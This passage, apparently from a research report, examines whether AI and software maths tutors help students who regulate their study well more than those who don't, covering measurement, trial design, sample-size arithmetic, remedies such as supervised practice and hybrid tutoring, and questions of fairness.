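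We also can't tell from this pattern how much self-regulation matters. With a timetable and a diagnostic test, students don't have to decide when to practise or what to practise, decisions that weak self-regulators often make badly. But a well-organised student with large gaps in her knowledge would benefit just as much. A trial could separate the effect of time from the effect of level by giving every class the same timetabled hours and randomly assigning some classes to work on the teacher's topic and others to work at each student's own level.

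## How to measure who gains and who loses

Few trials have measured students' self-regulation before giving them a tutor, and few have included enough students to tell an unequal benefit from chance.

### Questionnaires, spoken thoughts and logs

The easiest instrument to use at scale is a questionnaire, which a whole district could fill in during one lesson. *What Can Student-AI Dialogues Tell Us About Students' Self-Regulated Learning?* (Zhang, Lin and Wang, 2026) used one with 24 statements about setting goals, arranging a place to study, managing time, seeking help and similar habits. But the answers describe how students see themselves in general, and students may misremember, say what they think a teacher wants to hear, or tick boxes carelessly. *Delving Into the Psychology of Machines* (2025) notes that the best-known instrument, the Motivated Strategies for Learning Questionnaire,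 is still widely used even though a meta-analysis found that its scales correlate only weakly with academic performance.

Think-aloud protocols get closer to how students regulate their learning, but researchers have to classify what students say. In the chemistry study by Borchers and colleagues, two people separately classified the same 162 stretches of talk, and their agreement ranged from 0.77 to 1.00 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. According to *Temporal Assessment of Self-Regulated Learning by Mining Students' Think-Aloud Protocols*, such protocols predict achievement strongly, while questionnaires predict students' actual study behaviour poorly. The obstacle is time, since each of the ten chemistry students needed a session of 45 to 60 minutes. The sessions also differed from ordinary study because a researcher prompted anyone who fell silent for more than five seconds,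 and Amina gets no such prompts when she works in her bedroom.

Software logs cover every student for months without interrupting anyone. But they record only clicks, so a three-minute pause could be hard thinking or a phone call. What they record also depends partly on the software, because the same student may guess in one program and work carefully in another. And a tutor's own logs don't exist until students start using it, so researchers can't use them for a trait they need to measure beforehand.

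These methods often give different results. Zhang, Lin and Wang compared 98 university students' questionnaire answers with 421 of their chatbot conversations during a statistics course. Software scored how closely each conversation matched 22 patterns, such as asking about basic concepts before class or connecting topics afterwards. Correlations between the pattern scores and overall self-regulation on the questionnaire ranged from −0.23 to 0.16, so even the strongest pattern accounted for about 5% of the variation in questionnaire scores.

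Even that may be an overstatement. With 98 students, a correlation normally has to reach about 0.20 to be statistically significant, yet the paper reports one of 0.13 as significant. The researchers seem to have treated several conversations from the same student as if they came from different students. They also gave the questionnaire after students had used the chatbot for four weeks, so the answers may partly reflect that experience. A student who asks basic questions may simply know less statistics.

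Results were more encouraging in an introductory programming course, where *Understanding Self-Regulated Learning Behavior Among High and Low Dropout Risk Students* (2025) found logs and self-reports "generally consistent and complementary". A prediction model had flagged one student as likely to drop out, but the student passed with full marks, and only the student's own account explained why. The self-reports were fairly open-ended, though, which makes agreement easier to find than it would be with a correlation.

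Part of the disagreement is about what self-regulation is. *Self-reported and digital-trace measures of computer science students' self-regulated learning* describes two views of self-regulation, as a fairly stable attribute of a person and as a series of events. Questionnaires are meant to measure the attribute, while logs and think-aloud protocols record events. A moderator has to be an attribute, or at least last from the start of the school year until the test. *Tracking Patterns in Self-Regulated Learning* (2020) found that questionnaire answers explained students' online behaviour in the preceding weeks better than in the following ones, so even a questionnaire may capture recent habits more than lasting ones.

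### What study styles in a log predict

Many researchers group students by their logs and treat the groups as types of learner. Lyu and colleagues tested this on 5,000 learners from EdNet, a large set of records from an app that prepares people for an English exam. Each learner had answered at least 50 questions. About 18% stood out for revising their answers a lot, 9% for going straight to the problems, 5% for reading and 3% for watching videos. The other 65% were close to average.

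The researchers then divided each learner's answers into an early and a late half. They formed new groups from the early half alone and checked what those groups predicted about the late half. Without this split, the same late behaviour could have shaped both the groups and the outcome, so the groups would have predicted the outcome automatically.

| Outcome in the late half | Share of variation that the early groups explained |
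|---|---|
| Staying active across sessions | 10.6% |
| Finishing the questions | 2.1% |
| Answering correctly at the first try, without help | 0.3% |

The last figure could easily be chance. Some of the weakness must come from the measure, which used only 20 questions per learner. Someone who gets 70% right in the long run will typically score about ten percentage points above or below that on 20 questions. Only 59% of the learners had enough late answers to score at all, and nobody knows how they did in the real exam. But the same app and learners produced a clear result for persistence. A school that used such groups to decide whom to help would therefore find students likely to stop practising, but could miss those who practise without learning.

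The groups weren't very stable over time. Grouping learners by the first half of the record agreed only weakly with grouping them by the full record (0.25, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement), even though the full record includes the first half. A label like "reviser" may therefore describe only what a learner was doing that month.

### A model of unequal gains

Once there is a measure of self-regulation from before the tutor arrived, the basic model is short:

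**score = a + b × tutor + c × trait + d × (tutor × trait) + e × baseline**

Here *tutor* is 1 for students who were offered the tutor and 0 for the others, *trait* is self-regulation in SD above or below the average, and *baseline* is an earlier test score. The tutor's effect on a student with average self-regulation is *b*, and *c* is how much better strong self-regulators do without the tutor. The number that matters for inequality is *d*, which is how much the tutor's effect grows with each extra SD of self-regulation.

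Suppose *b* is 0.20, *c* is 0.30 and *d* is 0.10. The tutor then adds 0.30 SD for a student one SD above average in self-regulation and 0.10 SD for a student one SD below. If they started with the same test score, the gap between them is 0.60 SD without the tutor and 0.80 SD with it. If *d* were zero, the gap would be 0.60 SD with or without the tutor.

The model should also include a tutor × baseline term, because self-regulation and earlier scores are usually positively correlated. Without this term, *d* will include part of any extra benefit to students with higher earlier scores.

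### Why small trials miss unequal effects

Estimating *d* takes far more students than estimating an average effect. The statistician Andrew Gelman explains why in *You need 16 times the sample size to estimate an interaction* (2018). Take a trial with N students, half of them with the tutor, and suppose half of each group regulate their study well. Scores have an SD of 1, so the average of n scores has a variance of 1/n. The average effect is the difference between two averages of N/2 students each. The difference in effect between strong and weak self-regulators involves four averages, each from only N/4 students, and their variances add up:

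**standard error of the average effect = √(2/N + 2/N) = 2/√N**

**standard error of the difference = √(4/N + 4/N + 4/N + 4/N) = 4/√N**

With 400 students, the standard error is 0.10 SD for the average effect and 0.20 SD for the difference between the two kinds of student. A trial has an 80% chance of giving a significant result (80% power) when the true value is about 2.8 standard errors from zero. This trial can therefore reliably detect an average effect of 0.28 SD, but the difference between the two kinds of student would have to be about 0.56 SD to be detected as reliably. The Berlin experiment by Fischer and colleagues had nearly the same standard errors, 0.106 for the average effect and about 0.20 for the differences.

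In each row of this table, the average effect is 0.28 SD, which 400 students are enough to detect.

| Effect on weak self-regulators | Effect on strong self-regulators | Difference | Students needed to detect the difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.00 | 0.56 | 0.56 | 400 |
| 0.14 | 0.42 | 0.28 | 1,600 |
| 0.21 | 0.35 | 0.14 | 6,400 |

Detecting a difference between groups that is as large as the average effect takes four times the sample needed to detect the average effect itself, and detecting one half as large takes sixteen times. If researchers look for the difference in the last row with 400 students, they have about a 10% chance of a significant result. When they get one, the estimate will average around 0.48 SD, more than three times the true difference. Data Colada, a blog about research methods, speculates that many small studies of this kind appear to succeed mainly because researchers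 keep splitting the sample in new ways until they find a significant result.

The factor of sixteen rests on a guess that differences in effect between groups are usually half the size of the average effect, which some of Gelman's readers saw no reason to expect. Gelman calls this a reasonable baseline in his follow-up, *You need 16 times the sample size to estimate an interaction* (2023), and also works through larger differences. Tutors may sometimes produce these larger differences. In Sierra Leone, the estimate of 0.195 SD per SD of starting skill implies that the effect was about 0.31 SD larger for the stronger half than for the weaker half, which is more than the average effect of 0.26 SD.

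That trial also had an advantage that the formulas leave out, because it randomised whole classes. Differences between classes, such as a better teacher, make the estimate of the average effect less precise, but they largely cancel out when researchers compare students in the same class. This is partly why the trial's margin of error was narrower for the difference in effect by starting skill than for the average effect.

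A poor measure of self-regulation makes differences in benefit look smaller than they are. If a questionnaire correlates at only 0.5 with the trait it is meant to measure, a true *d* of 0.10 will look like 0.05, and detecting it will take four times as many students. Many studies also split students into "high" and "low" groups at the median, which is like discarding roughly another third of the sample, because it treats a student just above the median the same as the best planner in the school.

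### Heavy users and late sorting

Comparing students who use a tutor as recommended with those who don't can show a benefit where none exists, even in a large sample. Suppose a tutor teaches nothing, and ten in every hundred students reach the recommended dose. If those ten are keen students who would have gained 0.50 SD over the year anyway, and the other ninety would have gained 0.30, a company that compares the two groups will report a benefit of 0.20 SD. Comparing everyone who was offered the tutor with everyone who wasn't correctly gives zero, because both groups have the same share of keen students. Reports on the 5 percent who use a program as recommended can mislead in the same way, and they provide no information about the students most likely to fall behind.

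A subtler mistake is to sort students by something they did after the tutor arrived, which can make existing differences between students look like effects of the tutor. Suppose half the students with a chatbot try each problem first and average 70 on the exam, while the other half copy and average 50. Students without the chatbot average 60. The chatbot may have had no effect on scores, because the students who tried first might have averaged 70 without it, and the copiers 50. But comparing each group with the students who had no chatbot would make it look as though the chatbot raised scores by ten points for those who tried first and lowered them by ten for those who copied. The labels that Yi and colleagues gave students for how they used GPT have this problem.

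Principal stratification groups students by what they *would* do if they had the tutor. Whether a student would copy is like a trait from before the trial, so we can fairly compare would-be copiers who had the tutor with those who didn't. But nobody can see which students without the tutor would have copied. If their overall average is 60, the two types of student could average 70 and 50, or 60 each, and we can't tell which from the data without a further assumption.

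A common assumption is that a tutor has no effect on students who never open it. Suppose 40% of the students with access use the tutor and average 70, and the 60% who don't use it average 50. Students without access average 56. If the 60% of them who would not have used the tutor also average 50, the other 40% must average (56 − 0.6 × 50) ÷ 0.4 = 65, so the tutor adds five points for its users. This estimate is reliable only if the assumption holds, which looks doubtful in the Maryland trial, where grades reportedly fell among students who never opened the tutor.

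Another approach uses only information from before the trial, such as earlier scores and attendance, to predict who would use the tutor heavily, and then compares students with the same prediction across the treatment and control groups. The prediction is never perfect, so some students are misclassified, but the comparison stays fair. Abt Associates' *Exploring variation in impacts to learn more from impact studies* lists research on such methods for cases where the subgroup, such as heavy users, can be seen only among students who got the program. *Understanding Variation in Treatment Effects in Education Impact Evaluations* (Schochet, Puma and Deke, 2014) also treats subgroups that existed beforehand separately from those that form later.

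### The test and the scale

A test taken with the tutor switched on measures the student and the tutor together. Student A might score 90 with the tutor and 75 without it, while student B scores 88 and 55. The gap between them is 2 points with the tutor and 20 without it. Schools may reasonably care how well students work with AI, but that is a different skill and needs its own score.

Even an unassisted test can mislead if it is too easy or too hard. Suppose strong students start at 18 out of 20 and learn enough to gain five marks, while weak students start at 8 and learn enough to gain four. The strong students can't score above 20, so the gap appears to shrink from ten marks to eight. On a test with a higher maximum, it would have grown to eleven. A test that is too hard hides weak students' progress, as the grade-level exams in Rajasthan may have done.

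Whether a gap appears to widen or narrow can also depend on the scale. If strong students go from 60 to 72 marks and weak ones from 20 to 28, the gap widens from 40 marks to 44. In relative terms it narrows, because the weak students improved by 40% and the strong ones by 20%, which reduces the ratio of their scores from 3 to about 2.6. Both descriptions are correct, but the difference in marks probably matters more for a student competing for a college place.

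Pass rates are the most misleading measure, because the result depends on where the pass mark is. In the table, two groups with normally distributed scores start one SD apart, and both gain 0.2 SD.

| Pass mark | Passing before (stronger, weaker group) | Passing after (stronger, weaker group) | Change in the gap (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 93%, 69% | 96%, 76% | −4.4 |
| High | 31%, 7% | 38%, 10% | +4.4 |

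Even if every student gains the same amount from the tutor, the gap in pass rates can narrow in a district with a low pass mark and widen in one with a high pass mark.

### Averages that hide a spread

Bedoya, Bittarello and colleagues (2018) point out in *Distributional Impact Analysis* that an average effect misses both changes in inequality and harm to some individuals. Quantile effects show how the spread of scores changes. Researchers rank the students in each group by final score and compare those at the same rank. Suppose the 10th-percentile score is 36 with the tutor and 40 without, the median is 60 in both groups, and the 90th-percentile score is 84 with the tutor and 80 without. The tutor has then widened the gap between high and low scores without changing the median.

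A quantile effect compares the scores at the same rank with and without the tutor, but a student need not hold the same rank in both cases. Suppose three students would score 40, 60 and 80 without a tutor and 80, 60 and 40 with one. Every quantile effect would be zero, although one student gained 40 points and another lost 40. Quantile effects also can't replace a trait measured beforehand, because they don't identify which students are at the bottom. Those students may be poor planners or children who missed a year of school.

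Comparing school averages can also hide a widening gap within classrooms. For example, two schools might have average scores of 50 and 70, with the stronger half of every class averaging five points above the school average and the weaker half five points below. If an automated tutor raises every stronger half by five points and lowers every weaker half by five, both school averages and the gap between them stay the same, but the gap within each class doubles from 10 points to 20. A district that publishes only school averages would miss this change.

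### A plan for a school district

A district could avoid most of these problems by using records it mostly keeps already. For example, a district might have 6,400 seventh-graders in 32 schools, with eight classes of 25 in each school, and want to introduce an automated maths tutor over two years.

In September, before anyone can use the tutor, every student takes a maths test that covers several grades' work and fills in a short questionnaire on planning, checking and seeking help. The district adds a record of students' behaviour, such as how early they started last year's online homework, because two different measures are less likely to be wrong in the same way. It could also ask 20 students to think aloud over a few problems, to check that the questionnaire and the homework records measure what they appear to measure.

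A random draw within each school then decides which four classes start in October and which wait until the following autumn. If one teacher takes several classes, the draw should be among teachers, so that nobody teaches both with and without the tutor. This makes each school a small experiment. *Learning about and from variation* (2015), from the research organisation MDRC, describes how trials across many sites can show differences between students, subgroups and places. The waiting classes should carry on as usual, and someone should record what they do, since that determines what the tutor displaces.

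Access ends in mid-May. In mid-June everyone takes a test without the tutor, marked by people who don't know which classes had it, and they take another in September, before the waiting classes get access. The main analysis includes every student in the classes randomly assigned the tutor, even those who never opened it. Researchers should follow up with students who miss the test, because if weak planners in the tutor classes are the most likely to be absent, the tutor will look fairer than it is. Hours of use and chat logs can help explain the result afterwards, but researchers shouldn't use them to decide which students to include.

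Before the draw, the district publishes its planned comparisons, first by self-regulation, then by earlier maths scores and family income. If the tutor affects everyone equally, even three comparisons have about a 14% chance of producing at least one false positive, so the district should state in the plan how it will correct for this. It should also specify the scale it will use to measure the gap, commit to reporting gaps within classes, and state how large a difference would change the decision to expand.

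With 6,400 students and a questionnaire score that is not split into groups, the standard error of *d* would be 0.025 at best. The district could reliably detect a difference of 0.07 SD for each SD on the questionnaire. If the questionnaire correlates at 0.5 with real self-regulation, that corresponds to a true difference of 0.14 SD for each SD of self-regulation.

A district with only 400 seventh-graders can follow the same plan, but its standard error would be about 0.10. If it found a *d* of 0.08, the true value could plausibly be from −0.12 to 0.28. That range includes both a tutor that modestly helps weak planners catch up and one that leaves them well behind. Reporting "no significant difference" would be accurate but would probably give false reassurance. The district should publish the whole range and use the same questionnaire and test as its neighbours so that they can pool their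 results. Sixteen districts of that size would have 6,400 students in total.

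## Tutor design, protected time and human support as remedies

If a district finds that students who plan poorly gain less from an automated tutor than those who plan well, it can choose software that does more of the planning, set aside lesson time for practice, or pay people to keep students working. Each option takes a decision away from the student. But these remedies can raise average scores without narrowing the gap, or narrow it only while someone supervises. Few trials have followed students after the support ended, and most have compared students by earlier test scores instead of self-regulation.

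### Prompts, feedback and limits on answers

The simplest remedy is to ask students to plan. Kizilcec, Reich and their colleagues tried this across 247 online courses. Learners were more active at first, but the effect faded and completion rates did not rise, although smaller trials had suggested that a few minutes of planning could raise them noticeably.

Software can also keep prompting students while they work, but the tutor that led programming students through Zimmerman's cycle for six weeks didn't detectably improve their results either. One possible reason is that students can answer a question about their plan with whatever lets them move on.

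Well before LLM tutors existed, Ido Roll, Vincent Aleven and their colleagues built more specific feedback on help-seeking. It appeared immediately, for example when a geometry student clicked through hints too fast to read them. In a study of 67 students, the improvement in how they used help carried over to new material in the month after the researchers switched the feedback off. This is rare evidence that software can teach a study habit that outlasts the prompts. The habit's value is less clear if it doesn't help students learn geometry, though a month may be too short to tell.

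Designers can also limit how much of the work students hand over. In Turkey, the chatbot that gave hints prevented harm but didn't raise test scores. In Berlin, requiring students to read before using a chatbot did not help on average. These limits make it harder to skip the exercise, but they don't help a student who is stuck and doesn't ask for help.

### Tutors that start the conversation

Khan Academy first responded to the low use of Khanmigo by making the chat open automatically from 29 January 2026, so students no longer had to press an icon or a prominent "Tutor Me" button. Oreopoulos and Low detected no change in how often students wrote to Khanmigo, even after a mistake, or in how many messages they sent once they started.

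This comparison of the weeks before and after the switch could miss a small effect. But an open chat window still requires the student to think of something to write. Khan Academy's leaders acknowledged in 2026 that Khanmigo had been "a non-event" for most students, and the organisation redesigned it to start up automatically throughout practice. School districts received the redesign after the trial's teaching weeks had ended, so the trial can't show whether it works.

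In a small companion experiment in one class in the same district, researchers randomly varied whether students had an AI tutor and whether they had to use it after a mistake. Help from the tutor made students more likely to get the next question right. On a short test a week later, the estimated effect was positive but small, and too imprecise to distinguish from zero. As in Turkey, students' performance during practice was a poor guide to what they could do later.

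The best evidence that unrequested help can reach weaker students still comes from Maniktala and colleagues' logic tutor, which gave students partly worked steps. Students didn't have to explain what confused them, which is often the hardest part of asking for help. If a message only offers help, the student still has to explain. Timing is also difficult, because if the tutor points out a mistake that a student was about to notice, she loses the chance to find it herself.

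### Tutors that choose the next problem

Students who can't tell what they don't know will also struggle to choose what to practise. Angel Chung's team at the University of Pennsylvania built a tutoring system that chooses for them, and posted the results of a trial in March 2026. About 770 students from ten high schools in Taipei took a five-month after-school course in Python programming. All had the same AI tutor, which withheld answers. Half received practice problems in a fixed order, from easy to hard, while an algorithm set the difficulty of each new problem for the other half. According to The Hechinger Report, the algorithm used students' answers, how often they revised their code and the quality of their conversations with the chatbot.

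Students with the personalised order scored 0.15 SD higher on a final exam taken without the tutor. The researchers equated this with six to nine months of schooling, though Chung called the conversion "not a perfect estimate". Both groups had the same chatbot, so better explanations can't account for the difference, but extra practice might. Students with the personalised order practised for about an hour per module, and the others for half an hour or less. The researchers think that problems of the right difficulty kept students engaged, which would mean the algorithm made it easier to persist. The trial doesn't show how much the other students would have gained from another half-hour of ordinary problems.

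Students who were new to Python gained more from the personalised order than those with experience, who did just as well with the fixed one. Students from less elite schools also appeared to gain more. In India, de Barros and Ganimian similarly found that matching work to each student helped mainly the lowest quarter of a grade. A fixed sequence probably suits students who can tell when to slow down and review, which beginners often can't do.

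However, the Taipei students had all volunteered for an optional course that could strengthen a college application, and many were highly motivated and had highly educated parents. They were hardly the students schools worry about most. Choosing problems well doesn't help students who never open the program. And because the algorithm always chose the next problem, the results don't show whether students became any better at choosing for themselves.

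### Coaching teachers to make time for practice

Teachers can put practice on the timetable so that students don't have to decide when to do it. *Teaching Teachers to Use Computer Assisted Learning Effectively* (Oreopoulos, Gibbs and colleagues, 2024) tested whether coaching would help teachers do this. In Arlington, Texas, 224 maths teachers volunteered for the trial, and a randomly chosen half had a coach for the 2021–22 school year. The coaches, mostly university students, met teachers online for about half an hour a week. They helped teachers set Khan Academy assignments and pointed out students who were falling behind. The aim was for each student to practise for at least an hour a week.

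Across grades 3 to 8, coaching had no statistically significant effect on state maths scores. But the results differed between younger and older students:

| | Grades 3–6 | Grades 7–8 |
|---|---|---|
| Maths lessons per day | 70 minutes | 50 minutes |
| Average Khan Academy practice per week | 35 minutes | 8 minutes |
| Effect on state maths scores | +0.12 SD | Negative, not significant |

The figure for the younger grades is 0.17 SD without adjusting for students' characteristics. Teachers in these grades had the same students all day and could move lessons around, while teachers in the older grades had only 50 minutes with a class. The researchers separated the grades partly because practice had differed so much between them, so the difference in results is weaker evidence than one they had predicted.

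The paper reports effects of 0.12 to 0.22 SD, but the higher figure comes from a separate one-week experiment in Nashville. Researchers randomly assigned students one of two maths topics to review on Khan Academy, then tested them on both. Students scored 0.22 SD higher on the topic they had practised. A positive effect is much easier to achieve in this experiment than in Arlington's, because it compares a week of review with no review of that topic, rather than with a year of ordinary lessons.

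In both cities, the gains were concentrated in classes that averaged at least 35 minutes of practice a week. In Arlington, students in those classes scored about 0.2 SD higher than students with similar earlier scores in other classes. But classes were not randomly assigned to reach 35 minutes, and teachers who get a whole class practising every week are probably well organised in other ways too. In interviews, teachers whose classes practised a lot described fixed weekly routines, while one whose class practised little said the program "became just another task".

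Coaching also left large differences in practice time between classmates. Among students of coached teachers, only about a quarter of the variation was between classrooms. The rest was between students who had the same teacher and much the same opportunity to practise. Self-regulation may explain some of this, along with absences and help at home, but the researchers didn't measure self-regulation.

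Students who passed more exercises did better on the state test, and once the researchers accounted for the number passed, longer practice was no advantage. A teacher who checks only minutes could easily miss a student who spends a long time on the tutor without making progress.

In grades 3 to 6, estimated effects ranged from 0.08 to 0.22 SD across student groups, with no clear pattern by sex, race, family income or special education status. Coaching therefore seems to have raised average scores where students practiced, but there is little sign that it narrowed gaps.

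### A supervisor whose only job is practice

Students may practise for less time than the timetable allows. The remedial sessions in Tennessee totalled more than two hours a week, but Oreopoulos and Low recorded only about half an hour of Khan Academy practice. Assemblies, tests, absences and other activities took up much of the rest.

The problem was worse in the Indian state of Uttar Pradesh, where more than 100 government boarding schools had Khan Academy, plenty of tablets and teachers who had received training. Even so, only 44% of the 27,309 registered students logged on at any point in the 2023–24 school year. Internet connections failed, registering students took a long time, and teachers with several other programmes to run kept postponing the sessions.

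In the trial that followed, Oreopoulos and colleagues randomly chose 28 of 83 schools to receive a part-time supervisor for 31 weeks. The supervisors' only task was to make sure students practiced. They ran two sessions a week for each class in grades 6 to 8, dealt with technical problems, assigned exercises and stopped students from switching to games. They also helped run a campaign that rewarded regular practice with medals and earphones. The other 55 schools kept full access to Khan Academy.

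Among the 5,535 students who took both the first and last tests, those in the supervised schools scored 0.44 SD higher in maths. That analysis excludes six schools where researchers suspected cheating on the first test, including four supervised schools that had also dropped out because of technical barriers such as a lack of devices or internet access. When the researchers included these schools and used only the last test, the effect was 0.33 SD. The lower figure is probably a better guide for a government, because some of its schools would also lack a working connection.

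The extra practice alone seems too small to explain these gains. Supervision added about 37 minutes of active practice a week, or 19 hours over the trial. At the average rate in American classrooms, about 0.005 SD an hour, this would raise scores by only 0.1 SD. Supervised students also mastered about one more skill per hour of practice than students in the other schools, and the lessons that practice replaced may have been less effective than American ones. The two studies used different tests, so the comparison is rough, but it suggests that a good supervisor does more than increase practice time.

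Supervision helped weak students a great deal, but no more than it helped strong ones. The programme cost about $14 per student over the seven months, and 61% of that went to the supervisors' pay and training. Wages are low in Uttar Pradesh, so the same support would cost far more in Texas.

About 15 of the 37 extra minutes came outside school hours, including holidays. Students may have formed a habit of practising, but they weren't entirely regulating themselves, because the supervisors also promoted practice at home during the winter break and the prizes rewarded students who kept going.

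### Giving weaker students more of a tutor's time

Supervision gave every student in a school much the same support, but human tutors could spend most of their time with the students who need the most help. In hybrid tutoring, students practise with software while a human tutor follows their progress and steps in to explain or encourage. Gurung and colleagues had reason to expect this to help weaker students more, because in an earlier non-randomised study they found that adding human tutors to software had no significant average benefit on state tests, but students one standard deviation (SD) below average gained an extra 0.15 SD.

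Their 2026 study followed 635 students in grades 5 to 8 at an American middle school who practised maths on IXL. In the autumn they had only the software. In the spring, university students joined them on Zoom as tutors twice a week, for sessions with about 30 minutes of practice. Tutors approached students who had scored below their grade's median on the previous year's state test and spent about seven and a half minutes with each. Students at or above the median had to ask for help, by chat or by raising a virtual hand, and received one to three minutes each.

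This rule requires fewer tutors, because one tutor could cover about four weaker students or ten stronger ones. A school with 40 students in each group would need 14 tutors at a time, compared with 20 if tutors approached everyone.

To see whether the type of tutoring mattered, the researchers compared students just below the median with those just above it. The two groups should be very similar apart from how they got help. If progress jumped at the median in the spring, the type of tutoring would be a likely cause, unless the jump already existed. To account for that, the researchers used the autumn, when nobody had a human tutor, as a baseline. Economists call this a difference-in-discontinuities design.

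Gurung and colleagues found no significant jump at the median. Students there whom tutors approached progressed less than students who had to ask, by an estimated 0.33 times the national norm (p = .579). The norm is only three or four points on the test, depending on the grade. They take this as a sign that the median was a suitable place to divide the students. But the margin of error is about 1.2 times the norm in either direction, so either type of tutoring could have been much better than the other.

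The evidence that the policy narrowed the gap comes from comparing the average progress of students above and below the median. The table includes 287 students whose earlier scores were within roughly 0.7 to 0.9 SD of the median, depending on their grade. A value of 1 means students progressed as much as the national norm.

| | Autumn, software only | Spring, with human tutors | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
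| Below the median, tutors approached them | 1.19 | 2.18 | +0.99 |
| At or above the median, students asked | 1.46 | 1.70 | +0.24 |

The weaker group's progress improved more than the stronger group's, by 0.75 times the norm (p = .065). If the two types of tutoring were equally good, chance would produce a difference this large about one time in 15. The researchers also tested directly whether tutors' visits helped students more the further they were below the median. The estimate was in that direction, but the evidence was weaker (p = .247).

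Even the p-value of .065 is probably too low. The same winter test ended the autumn period and began the spring one, so a student who happened to do badly on it would seem to progress slowly in the autumn and quickly in the spring. The analysis treated the two periods as independent, so it underestimated how often a large difference between them would arise by chance.

Progress within the software also points the other way. Near the median, the weaker group became proficient in 2.2 fewer skills than the stronger group in the autumn and 3.7 fewer in the spring. That increase could be due to chance, but in the full sample the difference grew significantly, from 3.1 skills to 5.6. Both groups increased their practice time by similar amounts. The weaker students may have worked more slowly with a tutor and understood more of what they did, or the test results may have been partly luck.

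Average progress near the median rose by 0.61 times the norm after the tutors arrived. But every student had access to a tutor in the spring, so other changes between the two periods could have contributed.

Randomised trials provide better evidence that software can help a tutor teach more students. Gurung and colleagues describe a trial by Bhatt and colleagues in which a tutor worked with two of four students while the other two practised on a computer, and the pairs swapped each day. This arrangement raised state test scores by 0.23 SD and cost about 30% less than continuous tutoring, which had raised scores by 0.26 SD in an earlier trial. The trial shows that students can do well with half as much time with a tutor, but not whether the weakest students should get a larger share of that time.

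### A tutor at home

The Toronto trial in *Virtual Tutoring with Computer-Assisted Learning* offered extra help only to struggling students in grades 4 to 8. University volunteers joined each child online once a week while the child did exercises the teacher had already set. The tutors didn't need to prepare lessons, because their main job was to keep the child working. Students who weren't offered a tutor also used Khan Academy at school, so the trial measured only what the home tutor added.

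In the first year, families had to create an account on an outside website and book sessions themselves, and take-up was only 45%. In the second year, parents filled in one form and received a standing weekly appointment with a video link, and take-up rose to 83%. Other things also changed between the years, so the simpler process may not explain all of the increase.

Even with simpler enrolment, students who had started tutoring had a session in only about two-fifths of weeks. Most of the absent students hadn't given up, and those who missed one week were only slightly less likely to attend the next. Around a quarter of the missed weeks included a holiday or a school closure for staff training, and nobody rescheduled the sessions. Reminders and rescheduling might therefore recover some of the lost time.

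Over both years, the offer added about ten minutes of practice a week. It raised scores on an end-of-year maths test by an estimated 0.055 SD (95% confidence interval −0.09 to 0.20). Report-card marks rose by about 0.08 SD, which was borderline significant, and students in the second year said they enjoyed maths more. Because only struggling students received the offer, a real gain of this size would have helped them catch up slightly with their classmates, but the trial was too small to show whether they did.

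### What happens when the support ends

In the second year of the Toronto records, students offered a tutor practised for about 60 minutes in weeks with a session and 21 minutes in weeks without one, while students without the offer averaged 17 minutes. About 85% of the added practice came in weeks with a session. Little of it was independent, and the tutors increased practice mainly by being present.

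This supports the objection that outside regulation can leave learners dependent on it. A child who always practises at four o'clock on Tuesday because a volunteer is waiting doesn't have to remember, plan or resist doing something else. Zimmerman had the same worry about teachers who help too much. The Toronto results don't show that tutors weakened students' self-regulation, since students practised slightly more even without them, but the habit they built over a whole school year was small.

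Schools can become dependent on support staff too. In the third year of Mindspark in Indian government schools, the organisers reduced the presence of the computer lab assistants. Oreopoulos and colleagues report that use fell by about half, even though students and teachers had had two years to get used to the program, and recovered only after several months of intensive monitoring. The Arlington researchers hope that teachers can carry on without a coach once they know the routine, which would make coaching a one-time cost, but their trial covered only one year of coaching and didn't test this.

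Dependence on support can be acceptable. Schools give children timetables, deadlines and adults who notice when they stop working, and few people expect a ten-year-old to manage without them. A student who learns fractions under supervision still knows some fractions afterwards. If the support continues for as long as the student needs it, it may be enough that it works during that time. Dependence is a bigger concern for a seventeen-year-old about to start university, where nobody will check whether she practises.

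Fading is meant to avoid the problem by withdrawing support gradually as the student takes over. A tutor might first set the practice schedule, then ask the student to propose one, and finally only check whether she kept to it. To show that this works, a trial would need to take students who had all received full support and randomly assign them to keep it, lose it at once or have it fade. The researchers would then measure how often the students practised, whether they asked for useful help in a new topic, and how they scored on an unassisted test months later. A group that had never had support would show how much students' habits improve with age alone.

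The average could still hide a widening gap. In this invented example, strong and weak planners are equally common, and the figures are minutes of practice a week:

| | Before support | With full support | One term after it ends |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strong planners | 20 | 50 | 40 |
| Weak planners | 5 | 45 | 10 |
| Difference | 15 | 5 | 30 |

After the support ends, the average student practises for 25 minutes a week, twice as much as before, but the weak planners have lost nearly all of what they gained, and the difference between the groups is twice what it was at the start. A school that looked only at the average might reasonably call this a success. A fixed schedule for withdrawing support could easily widen the gap in this way, because some students will be ready long before others. It would be safer to withdraw support only when a student has practised for several weeks without reminders,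 and to restore it if she stops. Someone would have to keep checking, so the support would never disappear completely.

Schools that can't afford an outside supervisor also need to know how to organise regular practice. VoxDev, a website about research on economic development, calls this an open question and suggests continuous training for teachers, principals who protect practice time, and rewards for schools that meet practice targets. Researchers could test many of these ideas quickly by checking whether practice rises, without first waiting a year for test scores. They would still need the scores to know whether weaker students learned more, and another term without the extra support to see whether students kept practising.

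## What fairness requires of schools and companies that deploy tutors

Suppose a district tests an automated tutor and finds that every group of students learns more with it, but students who regulate their study well learn the most. Whether the district should buy the tutor depends partly on how it defines fairness and partly on how else it could use the same software.

### When everyone gains, but unequally

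The table gives average marks out of 100 on an unassisted test in an invented district, where strong and weak self-regulators are equally common. Students need about 50 marks to follow next year's course.

| What the district does | Strong self-regulators | Weak self-regulators | Average | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No tutor | 60 | 40 | 50 | 20 |
| Tutor that students use freely | 70 | 44 | 57 | 26 |
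| Tutor in supervised sessions | 64 | 50 | 57 | 14 |
| Tutor that replaces a weekly lesson | 72 | 37 | 54.5 | 35 |

The freely used tutor is the hard case because it helps weak self-regulators but widens the gap from 20 marks to 26. If fairness means equality, the tutor makes things less fair. The district could undo this by switching it off, but weak self-regulators would then lose four marks and gain nothing. The philosopher Derek Parfit called this the levelling-down objection. Most egalitarians reply that equality is one value among several, so a wider gap counts against the tutor but doesn't settle whether to use it.

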